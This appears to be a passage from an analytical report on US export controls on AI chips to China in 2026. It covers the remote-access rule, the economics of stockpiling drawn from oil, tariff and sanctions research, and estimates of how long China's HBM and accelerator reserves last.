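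The savings clause gives qualifying shipments 30 days to arrive. The thirtieth day is a Saturday, which probably explains why AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, gives the deadline as Monday 21 December. The clause covers only goods that were en route on 19 November, so a server still at the factory that day did not qualify.

Data centres that were already providing more than the threshold to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. This is a serious threat to a provider that needs to buy new chips every year, even if it could keep running the ones it has.

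The 90 days may be too short. An executive told the Financial Times that there was no guidance on how to apply, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026). BIS also makes claims, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable, about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects for Chinese customers. A cautious provider might therefore stop serving these customers before February.

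Nvidia was more cautious than the rule required. By 26 November it had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). Dell and Supermicro told buyers that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. The Financial Times' sources did not know whether the halt was temporary.

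SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule. Nanos and colleagues also mention at least $11 billion of trade in 2026, but that figure comes from customs statistics and includes many direct imports into China. The two amounts measure different things and may overlap, so adding them would be a mistake.

### The rush to reserve computing power

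Chinese companies had warning of a restriction long before BIS filed the rule on 16 November. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to restricted technology. The Senate had still not passed it in November. By 7 August, 101 days before the filing, BIS was studying how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), which was published after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

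The reported rush came only in the last week. Reuters reported on 12 November that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Its three sources said the companies feared that the controversy around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would help the bill pass. Huang resigned that week and returned on 23 November.

According to Reuters's sources, one major Chinese cloud provider had discussed internally whether to secure overseas capacity, and some companies had asked data-centre operators about reserving it. Smaller labs were considering doing the same in Southeast Asia. Reuters did not report any signed contracts or quantities, so its account is good evidence that Chinese companies were worried but weak evidence that they obtained more computing power.

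They were also watching Congress when the restriction came from BIS. On the day of the Reuters report, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) likewise predicted in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that the bill or similar legislation would move forward. The Information had reported by 13 November that a Commerce Department rule was coming, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). Companies that expected a Senate vote would have thought they had weeks or months, but the rule took effect seven days after the Reuters report.

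A contract signed in those seven days would probably not have qualified for the 90-day allowance, which is for data centres that were already providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies before 19 November. A data centre that had only promised to provide it would have needed to start almost immediately to qualify.

Two of Reuters' sources also said that traders in China had begun stockpiling restricted Nvidia chips because buyers feared a crackdown on smuggling. The traders presumably meant to resell the chips. The sources gave no quantities.

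### Why a reservation is not a stockpile

A company can keep using chips it already has in China after the United States bans further sales, but if it has reserved computing time instead, it depends on a provider abroad. That provider needs new chips, spare parts and often bank loans, and must obey US rules to get them. A later rule can therefore end the service even if the customer has a multi-year contract.

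Suppose two Chinese companies each want 1,000 H200s for two years from 1 November 2026. One installs the chips in China, and the other rents them in Malaysia. The rented chips have a combined TPP of 15.8 million, so the provider needs a licence by 17 February 2027. If BIS refuses the licence and the provider ends the service that day, the renting company will have had the chips for 108 of the 731 days it reserved, or about 15%. It may get some money back, depending on the contract, but it will have to find other chips.

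Reserved computing time also cannot be saved for later, unlike a spare chip, which loses value in storage but still works when installed. A company that rents chips can still protect itself by doing important work early. If it finishes training a model before the service ends, it can download the model's weights and keep using them on other chips.

A customer that rents chips does not have to buy servers or build a data centre, and can start as soon as a provider has chips free. Renting also avoids China's import limits, which were holding back H200 deliveries in 2026. A reservation that might last only three months could still be worth paying for if a company needed computing power immediately.

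### Further restrictions under discussion

The remote-access rule leaves at least one large gap. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. This does not require exporting the chips, so a rule based on exports does not easily cover it. The Remote Access Security Act could, because it would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access directly.

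The Senate had not passed the bill by early December. If it does not act before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the House will have to start again. Michael McCaul, a House Republican, said on 29 November that he expected bipartisan support for chip export legislation in the next Congress, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The MATCH Act, which would extend restrictions on chipmaking tools, is also pending.

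The administration could act sooner. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said the same day that the government would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. He also said sales of the next generation of chips would face stricter procedures. BIS is accepting comments on the remote-access rule until 19 January 2027 and could change the threshold or the list of countries afterwards.

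The reports from late November and early December mostly describe lenders and companies pulling back, even though these warnings give Chinese companies another reason to buy early. Banks have paused loans for some Southeast Asian projects, and data-centre operators that signed Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. In China, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told Tao that companies planning to run models on H200s would have to revise their plans, and that a long halt in shipments could speed up the move to Chinese chips. Reuters' sources reported stockpiling only by the grey-market traders, who had started before BIS filed the rule.

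## What economics and earlier embargoes show about buying ahead

A company that expects a restriction has to weigh the cost of buying too early against the cost of losing its supply. Economists have studied this choice for oil, for goods facing a tariff and for trade under the threat of sanctions. Their work helps explain why Chinese companies have ordered many more chips than they received, and why the signs of stockpiling are stronger for memory and chipmaking tools than for accelerators.

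### One buyer's choice

Suppose a company is considering buying an accelerator for price C, a year before it needs the chip. If a restriction cuts off supply during the year, the chip will be worth V, which is more than C because the company can no longer replace it at the normal price. If supply continues, the company will have spent kC for nothing, where k is the yearly cost of holding the chip as a share of its price. Most of this cost is obsolescence, since the same money would buy a better chip a year later, but it also includes interest and storage.

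If p is the probability of a cut, buying early pays when the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

p(V − C) > (1 − p)kC

In 2023, the largest Chinese companies paid about $10,000 for an A800, and in July of that year dealers were asking about $14,000. Reasonable round figures are therefore C = $10,000 and V = $15,000. The holding cost is harder to estimate, and k = 0.4 is only an assumption. The company then gains $5,000 if supply stops and loses $4,000 if it doesn't:

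p × 5,000 > (1 − p) × 4,000

p > 4,000 ÷ 9,000 ≈ 44%

It should buy early only if it thinks a cut is almost as likely as not. The table gives the threshold for other values, with C still at $10,000:

| Yearly holding cost | V = $12,000 | V = $15,000 | V = $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 17% | 5% |
| 20% | 50% | 29% | 9% |
| 40% | 67% | 44% | 17% |
| 60% | 75% | 55% | 23% |

Chips become obsolete quickly, which discourages stockpiling, but the prospect of scarcity encourages it. A company that expects a ban to make chips so scarce that each is worth three times its current price should buy early, even if it thinks a ban is fairly unlikely.

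Scarcity can also fully offset the cost of holding hardware by raising its resale price. Asking prices for H200 servers in China roughly tripled in the year to October 2026. A company that already owned one could have sold it at a profit, so it would have gained from buying early even without a new restriction.

The threshold also depends on how long the chip would sit unused. If the company needs it in three months instead of a year, the holding cost falls from 40% to about 10% and the threshold from 44% to 17%. The same rumour could therefore lead many companies to buy a quarter early, but few to build a reserve for the following year. If the company can use the chip immediately, it loses very little by buying early.

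A vague fear of an eventual ban gives a company less reason to stockpile, because it can wait and decide again next year. Suppose the company sees a 20% chance of a ban each year and would stockpile only if that yearly chance were above 44%. It would keep waiting, even though the chance of a ban within five years is 67%.

This calculation assumes that the company cares only about its average gain or loss. Huawei's phone business could not survive without processors, so the company had good reason to stockpile them even at a much lower probability of restrictions.

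### Inflated orders

Ordering chips can cost much less than buying them. If a company can order next year's chips without a deposit and cancel freely, it loses almost nothing if supply continues, so even a small risk of a supply cut makes ordering worthwhile. Orders should therefore respond much more strongly than deliveries to news of a possible restriction.

Companies may also order more than they want because they expect a shortage. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, model a manufacturer that sells to several identical retailers. The retailers order before anyone knows how much the manufacturer will produce. If it produces too little, it divides its output in proportion to the orders, so a retailer that ordered a tenth of the total receives a tenth of the output. Lee and colleagues prove that each retailer's best order is then larger than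 it would be with unlimited supply.

For example, suppose ten companies each need 100 chips and the manufacturer has 500. If they all order 100, each gets 50. If one company orders 200 instead, it gets:

500 × 200 ÷ 1,100 ≈ 91

The other nine now get about 45 each, so they also have a reason to order more. If all ten order 200, each gets 50 again, and total orders have doubled to 2,000 even though the companies need no more chips than before.

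In the model, retailers limit their orders because the manufacturer might fill them in full, leaving the retailers with goods they cannot sell. Free cancellation removes most of this risk. Lee and colleagues warn that in these conditions the manufacturer may learn little about real demand from orders, or even be misled by them. The orders for 6 million RTX Pro 5500s in 2026 are a likely example, and the H20 orders of early 2025 may be a milder one.

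Retail data suggest that real buyers behave this way. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* uses records from one supplier and 73 stores, covering 3,251 products over 1,370 days. When the supplier ran short, the stores rushed to build up their stocks. These rushes increased the study's measures of the bullwhip effect, the tendency of orders to fluctuate more than sales, by 6% to 19%. The increase was modest, but the stores were not facing a ban that might last for years.

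Sellers can lose a lot of money if they mistake inflated orders for real demand. *When Do Minor Shortages Inflate to Great Bubbles?* (Goncalves, 2002) cites the network equipment maker Cisco, which wrote off more than $2.5 billion of inventory because retailers had ordered too much.

Manufacturers can discourage buyers from ordering more than they need. General Motors allocated scarce cars according to dealers' past sales, which removes the reward for a large order. Manufacturers can also use contracts that gradually limit changes to an order. In a common form described by Lee and colleagues, the buyer sends a forecast 18 weeks before delivery, can change it by up to 30% four weeks later, and can change the new figure by up to 15% four weeks after that, when it becomes binding. Orders for AI chips under a contract like this would be much better evidence of what Chinese companies needed.

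### Why private companies may store too little

After the Arab oil embargo of 1973–74, economists began to ask whether governments should hold reserves or leave stockpiling to private companies. A 1975 US law set a target of one billion barrels for a national oil reserve, half to be bought by the end of 1982, according to *Stockpiling Strategies and Cartel Prices* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1977).

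Nichols and Zeckhauser model a cartel that sets the price of a commodity, and they treat an embargo as the extreme case of an infinite price. In their simplest, two-period version, the importing country's government can buy a reserve in the first period and release it in the second. The country then needs fewer imports in the second period, so the cartel does best by charging less.

Suppose, for example, that the number of units consumers buy in each period is 100 minus the price, that production and storage are free, and that neither side discounts the future. Without a reserve, the cartel charges 50 in both periods. With a reserve, the model gives a first-period price of about 53, a reserve of about 29 units and a second-period price of about 35. The government loses about 520 by buying at 53 and selling at 35. Consumers lose about 140 from the higher price in the first period but gain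 about 840 from the lower price in the second, a net gain of about 700.

No private company would hold this reserve, because it would bear the whole loss while every consumer shared the gain. Similarly, Nichols and Zeckhauser argue that if a large national stockpile makes an embargo less likely, every company benefits from each company's purchases, so private companies buy less than would be best for the country. Companies may also buy less because they expect the government to impose price controls or a special tax if a crisis makes their stocks valuable.

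Another reason is the lack of insurance. *An Economic Analysis of Optimal Oil Independence* points to the lack of markets for contracts that pay out only in particular circumstances, such as a supply cut. A company that could buy such a contract would not have to rely only on its own estimate of the embargo risk, since its price would reflect what others expected.

Chinese stockpiling may not deter US restrictions in this way. In October 2023, the US government brought forward its ban on the A800 and H800 while Nvidia was hurrying to deliver them. In 2025, the Institute for Progress used the size of the H20 orders to argue for a ban. Large orders can therefore increase the risk of restrictions for every other buyer. When they do, companies that consider only their own interests will order too much.

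### Why they may store too much

Buyers also push up one another's costs. *Competitive Procurement Under Demand Uncertainty* models countries that stockpile the same scarce commodity at a price that depends on how much they all buy. The countries have a strong incentive to cooperate, because each ignores how its purchases raise prices for the others.

Buying ahead can make a crisis worse. According to *Inventory Optimization in the U.S. Petroleum Industry*, many observers blamed private stockpiling for much of the rapid rise in oil prices during two of the three supply shocks before the study. Companies bought oil because they expected to profit from higher prices, and their purchases helped raise prices.

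If prices cannot rise enough, buyers face shortages instead. *Stockpiling and Shortages* (Klumpp and Su, 2024) studies the rush for toilet paper during the COVID-19 pandemic. People who expect empty shelves buy more, which empties the shelves and seems to confirm their fears. In the paper's model, the same supply can lead to either mild or severe stockpiling, depending on what people expect others to do.

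In the summer of 2023, large companies faced shortages of A800s, and smaller ones faced rapidly rising dealer prices. A company that hurried to buy may have been responding as much to other Chinese buyers as to the US government.

### Earlier embargoes, and how chips differ from oil

Before US oil exports to Japan stopped in August 1941, Japan had built up a large reserve, by most accounts roughly two years' supply. The reserve let Japan delay a decision, but not indefinitely, since its position would weaken with every month it waited. In December it went to war, partly to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies.

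During the apartheid-era embargoes, South Africa's government stored crude oil in disused coal mines and kept the quantity secret, so outsiders could not tell how long the country could hold out. The same problem affects estimates of China's chip reserves.

South Africa also made fuel from coal, which was expensive but did not depend on foreign suppliers. Arad and Hillman's *Embargo Threat, Learning and Departure from Comparative Advantage* models how a country under threat of an embargo can lower its future production costs by making the good at home now and learning from experience. The Chinese government seems to have reasoned similarly in 2026, when it limited imports of the H200 and told companies to use Chinese chips first for inference. This policy gives Chinese chipmakers more practice and more customers, but leaves companies with a smaller stockpile than they could have built.

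Oil is far cheaper to hold than an unused accelerator. Nichols and Zeckhauser cite a US government estimate that salt-dome storage cost about $1 per barrel to build and less than one cent per barrel a year to run. Oil also does not become obsolete, so the main cost of holding it is interest. If the yearly holding cost is 10%, the threshold in the earlier example is 17%, compared with 44% for the chip.

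Oil is gone once it is burned, so a country that expects an embargo has to set some aside. An AI accelerator can run for years, so a company that expects a chip ban can install its chips immediately and still have them after the ban, as High-Flyer did with its A100s. This makes chip stockpiles harder to recognise, because the chips that protect a company against a ban may all be in use.

High-bandwidth memory is more like oil than finished accelerators are, because accelerator makers use it up in production. Chipmaking machines become obsolete more slowly than accelerators, so they are cheaper to stockpile. The model therefore predicts more stockpiling of memory and chipmaking machines than of finished accelerators, which fits the evidence from China fairly well.

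### How importers respond to tariffs

Tariffs provide better data on buying ahead than chip bans do, because trade continues after a tariff takes effect. The clearest test comes from the 1990s, when the United States decided every summer whether to renew China's normal tariff status. Importers knew when the decision would come and how far tariffs could rise, but not whether the United States would renew the status.

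*Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty* (Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian, 2024) found that monthly imports rose before each renewal decision and fell after the renewal. The swing from peak to trough was 62% of the possible tariff increase, so if a product's tariff could have risen by 30 percentage points, its imports would have swung by about 19%. The effect was stronger for goods easier to store.

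Importers did this even though they apparently put the chance of losing the normal tariffs at only about 3.2% a year. That figure is the probability that makes a model of importers' inventories match the data. An earlier version of the study, from 2019, estimated about 6%, with a peak of 11% in 1994, so the result depends a good deal on the method.

A risk of 3.2% is far below the 44% threshold for the accelerator, but most importers were probably not building a year's reserve. Their goods arrived in occasional large shipments, and a company with an order due soon could simply place it earlier. In the 2019 version, Alessandria and colleagues illustrate their model with goods that lose 2.5% of their value each month, or roughly 30% a year. At that cost, a 3.2% risk of a 30% tariff justifies buying about 12 days early:

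(0.032 × 0.30) ÷ (0.968 × 0.30) × 365 ≈ 12 days

Twelve days' purchases are about 40% of a normal month's imports. If many companies buy that much early before the same decision, they can create a clear peak in monthly data without stockpiling much.

Companies delay purchases when they expect a tariff to fall. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) removed many tariffs in stages, usually on 1 January, and importers knew about 96% of the cuts at least a year ahead. *How Does Trade Respond to Anticipated Tariff Changes?* (Khan and Khederlarian, 2018) found that for each percentage point of an expected cut, US imports from Mexico fell by 6% in November and December compared with the middle of the year, as companies used up their stocks, then rose by 12% in the first few months after the cut.

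Imports can therefore be a poor measure of how much of a product companies are using. In a later version of their paper, Khan and Khederlarian (2021) estimated that the yearly response to tariffs was 56% larger when measured by imports than by the goods companies consumed. A sudden rise in China's chip imports could also be a misleading measure of how fast its computing capacity is growing.

Companies sometimes start stockpiling before a trade restriction is formally announced. *Tariff Front-Running* (Carreras-Valle and Lee, 2026) matched shipping records to the accounts of 5,776 US importers to study the tariffs of 2018 and 2019. Imports and inventories began to rise about a year before a tariff took effect, around the time the government opened its investigation. The companies also bought more of the same products from countries that the tariff would not affect, perhaps to test new suppliers.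 In the paper's model, companies then use up the extra stock over three to four quarters.

Chinese chip buyers have had similar early signals, such as the first reports in January 2025 that the United States might restrict the H20. But US importers could expect to receive their orders, at least at a higher price, whereas a chip ban can cancel an order. US importers could also buy from other countries, while Chinese companies had few good alternatives to Nvidia.

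Importers seem more likely to buy ahead when a product has few alternatives. In May 2024, the US government announced higher tariffs on several Chinese products, which took effect on 27 September. *Did Importers Try to Front-Run Recent Tariffs on China?*, by Kansas City Fed economists Cook, Dzholos and Matschke (2025), found that imports of Chinese electric-vehicle batteries, which are hard to replace, rose by 15% after the announcement. It found no sign that companies had hurried to import Chinese steel and aluminium.

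### Imports before the 2025 US tariffs

The rush before President Trump's tariffs of April 2025 was much larger. CNN (2025) reported that US goods imports rose by 51% in the first quarter, while Apricitas' *Tariffs are Already Stalling the Economy* (2025) gives an increase of nearly 11%. The two figures agree. The first is an annual rate, which shows how much imports would grow if they rose at the same pace for four quarters:

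1.51^(1/4) ≈ 1.109

Imports in the quarter were therefore only about 11% higher than in the quarter before. Reports that leave out "annual rate" make the rush look almost five times as large.

Buying ahead was also uneven. Pantheon Macroeconomics found little stockpiling in most industries, and a few products made up most of the extra imports. Many companies may have lacked the money or space for more stock, or expected the government to change its plans.

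The timing of the early buying was clearer than its size. De Soyres, Goernemann and Machol (2025) found in *Racing Against Tariffs*, a Federal Reserve note, that US imports from several countries jumped in March, just before the 2 April date the government had announced for new tariffs. US imports of chemicals from the euro area then fell sharply in April, reversing most of the increase. We would expect this pattern if companies had mainly moved their purchases earlier.

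Imports of Taiwanese information technology also jumped in March, but they continued to rise in April. Taiwan makes many of the world's AI servers, and demand for them was growing quickly, so part of the March increase may have been unrelated to tariffs. In a fast-growing market, imports can keep rising even after companies have brought some purchases forward, so growth could also hide any drop in server imports after the AI Diffusion Rule's May 2025 deadline.

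### Threatened sanctions

Sanctions resemble chip controls more closely than tariffs do, because they can stop trade completely. *The impact of economic sanctions on international trade* (Afesorgbor, 2016) compared threatened with imposed sanctions between 1960 and 2009. It used a gravity model, which estimates how much two countries would normally trade, based on factors such as the size of their economies and the distance between them. Trade was higher than expected after a threat and lower after sanctions took effect.

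Afesorgbor suggests that companies may have stockpiled after the threats, but total trade figures do not show why they bought more. Threats might also be more common between countries whose trade is already growing. The effect of actual sanctions is easier to establish. In *From Imposition to Lifting*, Kwon, Nagengast and colleagues (2026) estimate that sanctions reduce trade between the two sides by 58%. Since about 42% of trade survives on average, a buyer that expects sanctions does not always need enough stock to replace all its imports.

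Russian trade data, by contrast, show no sign of buying ahead of the sanctions that followed the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Threat of Sanctions*, matched Russian customs records with the products that nine governments sanctioned. Governments introduced most of these sanctions in March and April 2022, and imports of the affected products did not rise unusually beforehand. Trade in products sanctioned later began to fall many months before the sanctions applied.

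After one country sanctioned a product, Russia also imported less of it from countries that never restricted it during the study. Egorov and colleagues estimate that the sanctions added after April 2022 reduced Russia's imports by almost $36 billion over 2022 and 2023, or about one and a half months' worth. Two-thirds of the loss came from trade that was threatened with sanctions but not restricted.

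Sellers' decisions are a likely reason for the difference from Afesorgbor's result. A Russian importer might have wanted to stockpile, but a foreign supplier that expected sanctions had reason to stop taking orders, avoid new contracts or leave the country. Customs data cover only completed trade, so researchers cannot use them to separate buyers' decisions from sellers'. Many suppliers were also under public pressure to leave Russia, which would not be true of every threat of sanctions. However, Egorov and colleagues adjust for boycotts and other changes that affected a whole country's trade.

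Nvidia has reacted in opposite ways. It tried to speed up deliveries to China in October 2023, but halted server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries in November 2026. Buyers in those countries may have been more eager than ever to stockpile, but they could not without a willing seller.

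## How long the stockpiles last

How long stocks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and bare dies last depends on how fast chipmakers use them. A stock of accelerators rarely runs out, but it meets less and less of its owner's needs.

### When Huawei's foreign memory would run out

Analysts call the time until a stock runs out its runway:

runway = stock ÷ (yearly use − yearly new supply)

If new supply is at least as large as use, the stock never runs out.

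China's estimated 13 million HBM stacks were enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, at eight stacks each. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship 805,000 Ascend chips that year. With no new supply, the memory would last:

13,000,000 ÷ 8 ÷ 805,000 ≈ 2.0 years

Yet the same article predicted that China would run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025. It does not reconcile the two figures, but accounting for the HBM that Huawei had already used or lost in production closes much of the gap.

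Huawei's shipments in 2024 had already taken about 2 million stacks. Of the 805,000 chips for 2025, Patel and colleagues expected 653,000 to be 910Cs. If the rest were 910Bs with four stacks each, the year's shipments needed:

653,000 × 8 + 152,000 × 4 ≈ 5.8 million stacks

That would leave about 5.1 million stacks at the end of 2025. Some chips also fail during packaging, and the memory attached to them may be lost. The table applies the 70% success rate that AI Frontiers assumes for Chinese production, and supposes that Huawei kept producing at its 2025 rate:

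| Assumption | Stacks used by end of 2025 | Stacks left | Stock runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All packaged chips work | 7.9 million | 5.1 million | Mid-November 2026 |
| 70% work | 11.2 million | 1.8 million | Mid-March 2026 |
| 70% work, and other companies used 1.8 million stacks | 13.0 million | None | End of 2025 |

The last row matches the SemiAnalysis forecast and is plausible because several other Chinese companies were buying HBM in 2024. But Patel and colleagues may have reasoned differently, since they assume no losses when converting stacks into chips. Their estimate of 13 million could also be too high.

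Patel and colleagues expected a lack of HBM to limit Huawei to 805,000 chips in 2025, when it had enough dies for 1,175,000. Yet their estimate of the total HBM stock was more than twice what those 805,000 chips needed. The reason may be that a company that cannot replace its HBM has good reason to slow production before it runs out.

Huawei's die bank would have lasted for a similar time. If Huawei had used only its 2.9 million TSMC dies, shipments in 2024 and 2025 would have taken almost 2 million of them, and the rest would have lasted until about August 2026. Patel and colleagues expected the bank to run out by June, but thought SMIC could supply enough new dies by then.

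### How much HBM China can make

Forecasts of Chinese HBM production in 2026 differed widely. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to produce about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. AI Frontiers predicted that Chinese manufacturers would make about 7 million "dies", enough for about 600,000 chips.

A die would normally mean one layer of a stack. AI Frontiers, however, assumed eight stacks per chip and a 70% success rate in packaging:

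7,000,000 ÷ 8 × 0.7 ≈ 610,000 chips

The result matches its forecast only if "dies" means complete stacks. If "dies" means single layers, with eight in each stack, 7 million dies would make 875,000 stacks, enough for only about 77,000 working chips.

How long the reserve lasts depends heavily on the choice of forecast. In the table's second row, Huawei starts 2026 with 1.8 million stacks and uses 8.3 million a year. CXMT's 2 million stacks would make the reserve last less than three and a half months, up from about two and a half. If Huawei received all 7 million stacks, the reserve would last about 16 months.

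CXMT's factory capacity provides a rough check. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that the company set aside about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and would reach nearly 30,000 by the end of 2026. If capacity rose steadily, the average for the year was 17,500. They assume that only about 25% of CXMT's HBM3 survives both chipmaking and stacking. Assuming 600 dies per wafer and eight layers per stack, CXMT could make:

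17,500 × 12 × 600 × 0.25 ÷ 8 ≈ 3.9 million stacks

This is probably too high for 2026. Some of the wafers that CXMT started in the autumn would not become finished stacks by December. In June, Wang and colleagues believed the company was still struggling to produce a stable supply of HBM3.

CXMT also had a financial reason to make less HBM than it could. A wafer of ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and prices were so high in early 2026 that CXMT's operating margin reached about 70%. According to Wang and colleagues, the prospectus for its stock market listing does not mention HBM. They expect CXMT to expand HBM production anyway, partly because the Chinese government wants it to.

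By autumn, CXMT had apparently begun making small quantities of the faster HBM3E, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. According to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers by late October and expected to begin limited production within two months. Only 20% to 30% of its output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. One source said the samples performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3.

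*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume. The forecast of 7 million stacks was therefore almost certainly much too high for 2026, and even 2 million may have been optimistic.

CXMT had probably also bought enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027, according to an analysis cited by AI Frontiers. After that, it would have trouble expanding production or developing faster memory.

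### Signs of a shortage in 2026

No company has announced running out of stockpiled HBM. In February 2026, AI Frontiers wrote that Huawei still relied mainly on memory it had stockpiled from Samsung, so the reserve seems to have lasted a little longer than SemiAnalysis predicted.

Chinese accelerators had become much more expensive by September. Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reports that the price of an Ascend 910C board had risen from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000. Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan for its forthcoming 950DT, an increase of 20% to 50% in two months. Cambricon, another large Chinese chip designer, had raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30%.

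Reuters' sources blamed the cost of HBM, which they said typically sold on China's grey market for several times what foreign buyers paid. Memory was scarce worldwide in 2026, so Chinese prices would probably have risen even without export controls, but a worldwide shortage cannot explain the difference between Chinese and foreign prices.

*HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei had asked some customers to find their own memory. Huawei would have had little reason to ask if it had plenty of suitable memory. A broker in Shenzhen said that an HBM3E stack cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. But most of the stockpile was probably HBM2E, which may not work in chips designed for faster memory, so Huawei could have been short of memory for its new products while it still had some for the 910C.

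The 910C's price suggests that its memory was much cheaper than what the broker was selling. The board's price of 110,000 yuan is about $16,400 at the exchange rate Reuters used. Eight HBM3E stacks at $4,000 each would cost $32,000, almost twice as much as the whole board. The 910C uses HBM2E, which should cost less, and Huawei may still have been using stacks it bought before the ban.

Chinese AI chip production reportedly doubled in 2026, although Patel and colleagues had predicted that Huawei would make fewer Ascend chips than in 2025. Both claims could be right if other Chinese designers increased production quickly. Patel and colleagues also assumed that no HBM was smuggled into China, which turned out to be wrong.

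Huawei may also have found a new supplier. It says its Ascend 950 chips use two kinds of its own HBM, but it has not disclosed where or how the memory is made. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of its 2026 production depended on the old stockpile.

Even with higher production, Huawei could not meet demand. Its rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said in October that the supply of Ascend chips was far below what Chinese customers wanted, according to *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. Another Huawei executive, Yu Chengdong, said China's advanced factories could not make enough chips for both phones and AI. If so, dies were also in short supply, and SMIC had not overcome that shortage as completely as Patel and colleagues expected.

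### How installed chips lose relative value

An accelerator does the same amount of work each day whether or not its owner can buy another one, but that amount changes relative to the owner's needs and other companies' computing power.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had been doubling about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year. If total world capacity grows at the same rate, a stock that starts with 10% of it falls to 4% after one year and 1.6% after two:

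10% ÷ 2.5 = 4%

4% ÷ 2.5 = 1.6%

The decline can be faster for some kinds of work. Epoch AI estimated in November that the world's capacity to run AI agents, counting all chips sold to date, had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips are much better at running them. At that rate, a stockpile that provides 10% of this capacity would provide about 2.2% a year later. Epoch AI expects the growth to slow.

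Suppose a company has 10,000 accelerators, all in use, and its need for computing power grows 2.5-fold a year. After two years it needs the equivalent of 62,500 accelerators, so the original 10,000 cover only 16% of its needs. To fully cover two years of growth, it would need a reserve equivalent to 52,500 accelerators, more than five times the number already in use.

At the same rate, 01.AI's needs would have grown almost fourfold over the 18 months that it said in 2023 its chips would cover.

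Better software lets a company serve more people with the chips it already has. Patel and colleagues mention that Chinese companies process many users' requests together and divide the stages of inference between different machines, but their foreign competitors can use these methods too.

Hardware failures matter less than growth. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta described 54 days of training on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100s. Unexpected problems interrupted the work 419 times, and Meta attributed 58.7% of the interruptions, or about 246, to the processors and their memory. If each of these had permanently disabled a different chip, the yearly failure rate would have been:

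246 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 10%

The rate of permanent failure was probably lower, because engineers can often restart or repair a faulty processor. Even at 10% a year, 8,100 of 10,000 chips would work after two years. In the earlier example, failures at that rate would leave the stock with about 1.3% of world capacity after two years, instead of 1.6%.

Failures could be more serious for a company that can no longer get repairs or replacements from the manufacturer. It would have to keep some chips as spares or take parts from broken machines, so it could not use its whole stockpile for additional work.

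### What companies said about their reserves

In November 2023, a few weeks after the United States restricted the A800 and H800, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on an earnings call that the company had one of China's largest inventories of AI chips. He said this was enough to develop its Hunyuan model for at least a couple more generations.

Lau made a similar claim in May 2025, a month after the H20 restriction. He said Tencent had enough high-end chips to train a few more generations of models, and that it could get good results with smaller groups of chips than US companies had thought necessary.

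The second statement does not prove that the 2023 reserve had hardly shrunk, because Tencent had bought H20s in the meantime and a "generation" has no fixed length or size. A company can also make its chips last more generations by training smaller models. On both occasions, Lau was speaking to investors worried about US restrictions, so he had reason to sound confident.

In November 2023, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said that the company's chips would let it keep improving its Ernie model for one or two years. Baidu was still releasing models in November 2025, two years later. But it also designs its own accelerators, so those releases do not show how long its Nvidia chips met its needs.

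Alibaba was more pessimistic. The same month, it cancelled a plan to list its cloud division as a separate company, and said the new US restrictions could make it harder to provide cloud services and fulfil existing contracts. A cloud company sells computing power, so it needs more chips as customer demand grows. A reserve that would let Tencent train several models might not support a growing cloud business for long. Alibaba may have had other reasons to cancel the listing, including doubts about what investors would pay.

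Investors asked Chinese chip designers similar questions after the remote-access rule of November 2026, which also tightened requirements for the factories that make and package advanced chips. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* reports that Biren said it had already replaced the affected components and services with Chinese or in-house ones. Iluvatar CoreX and Enflame said they were working with Chinese suppliers and that production was going to plan.

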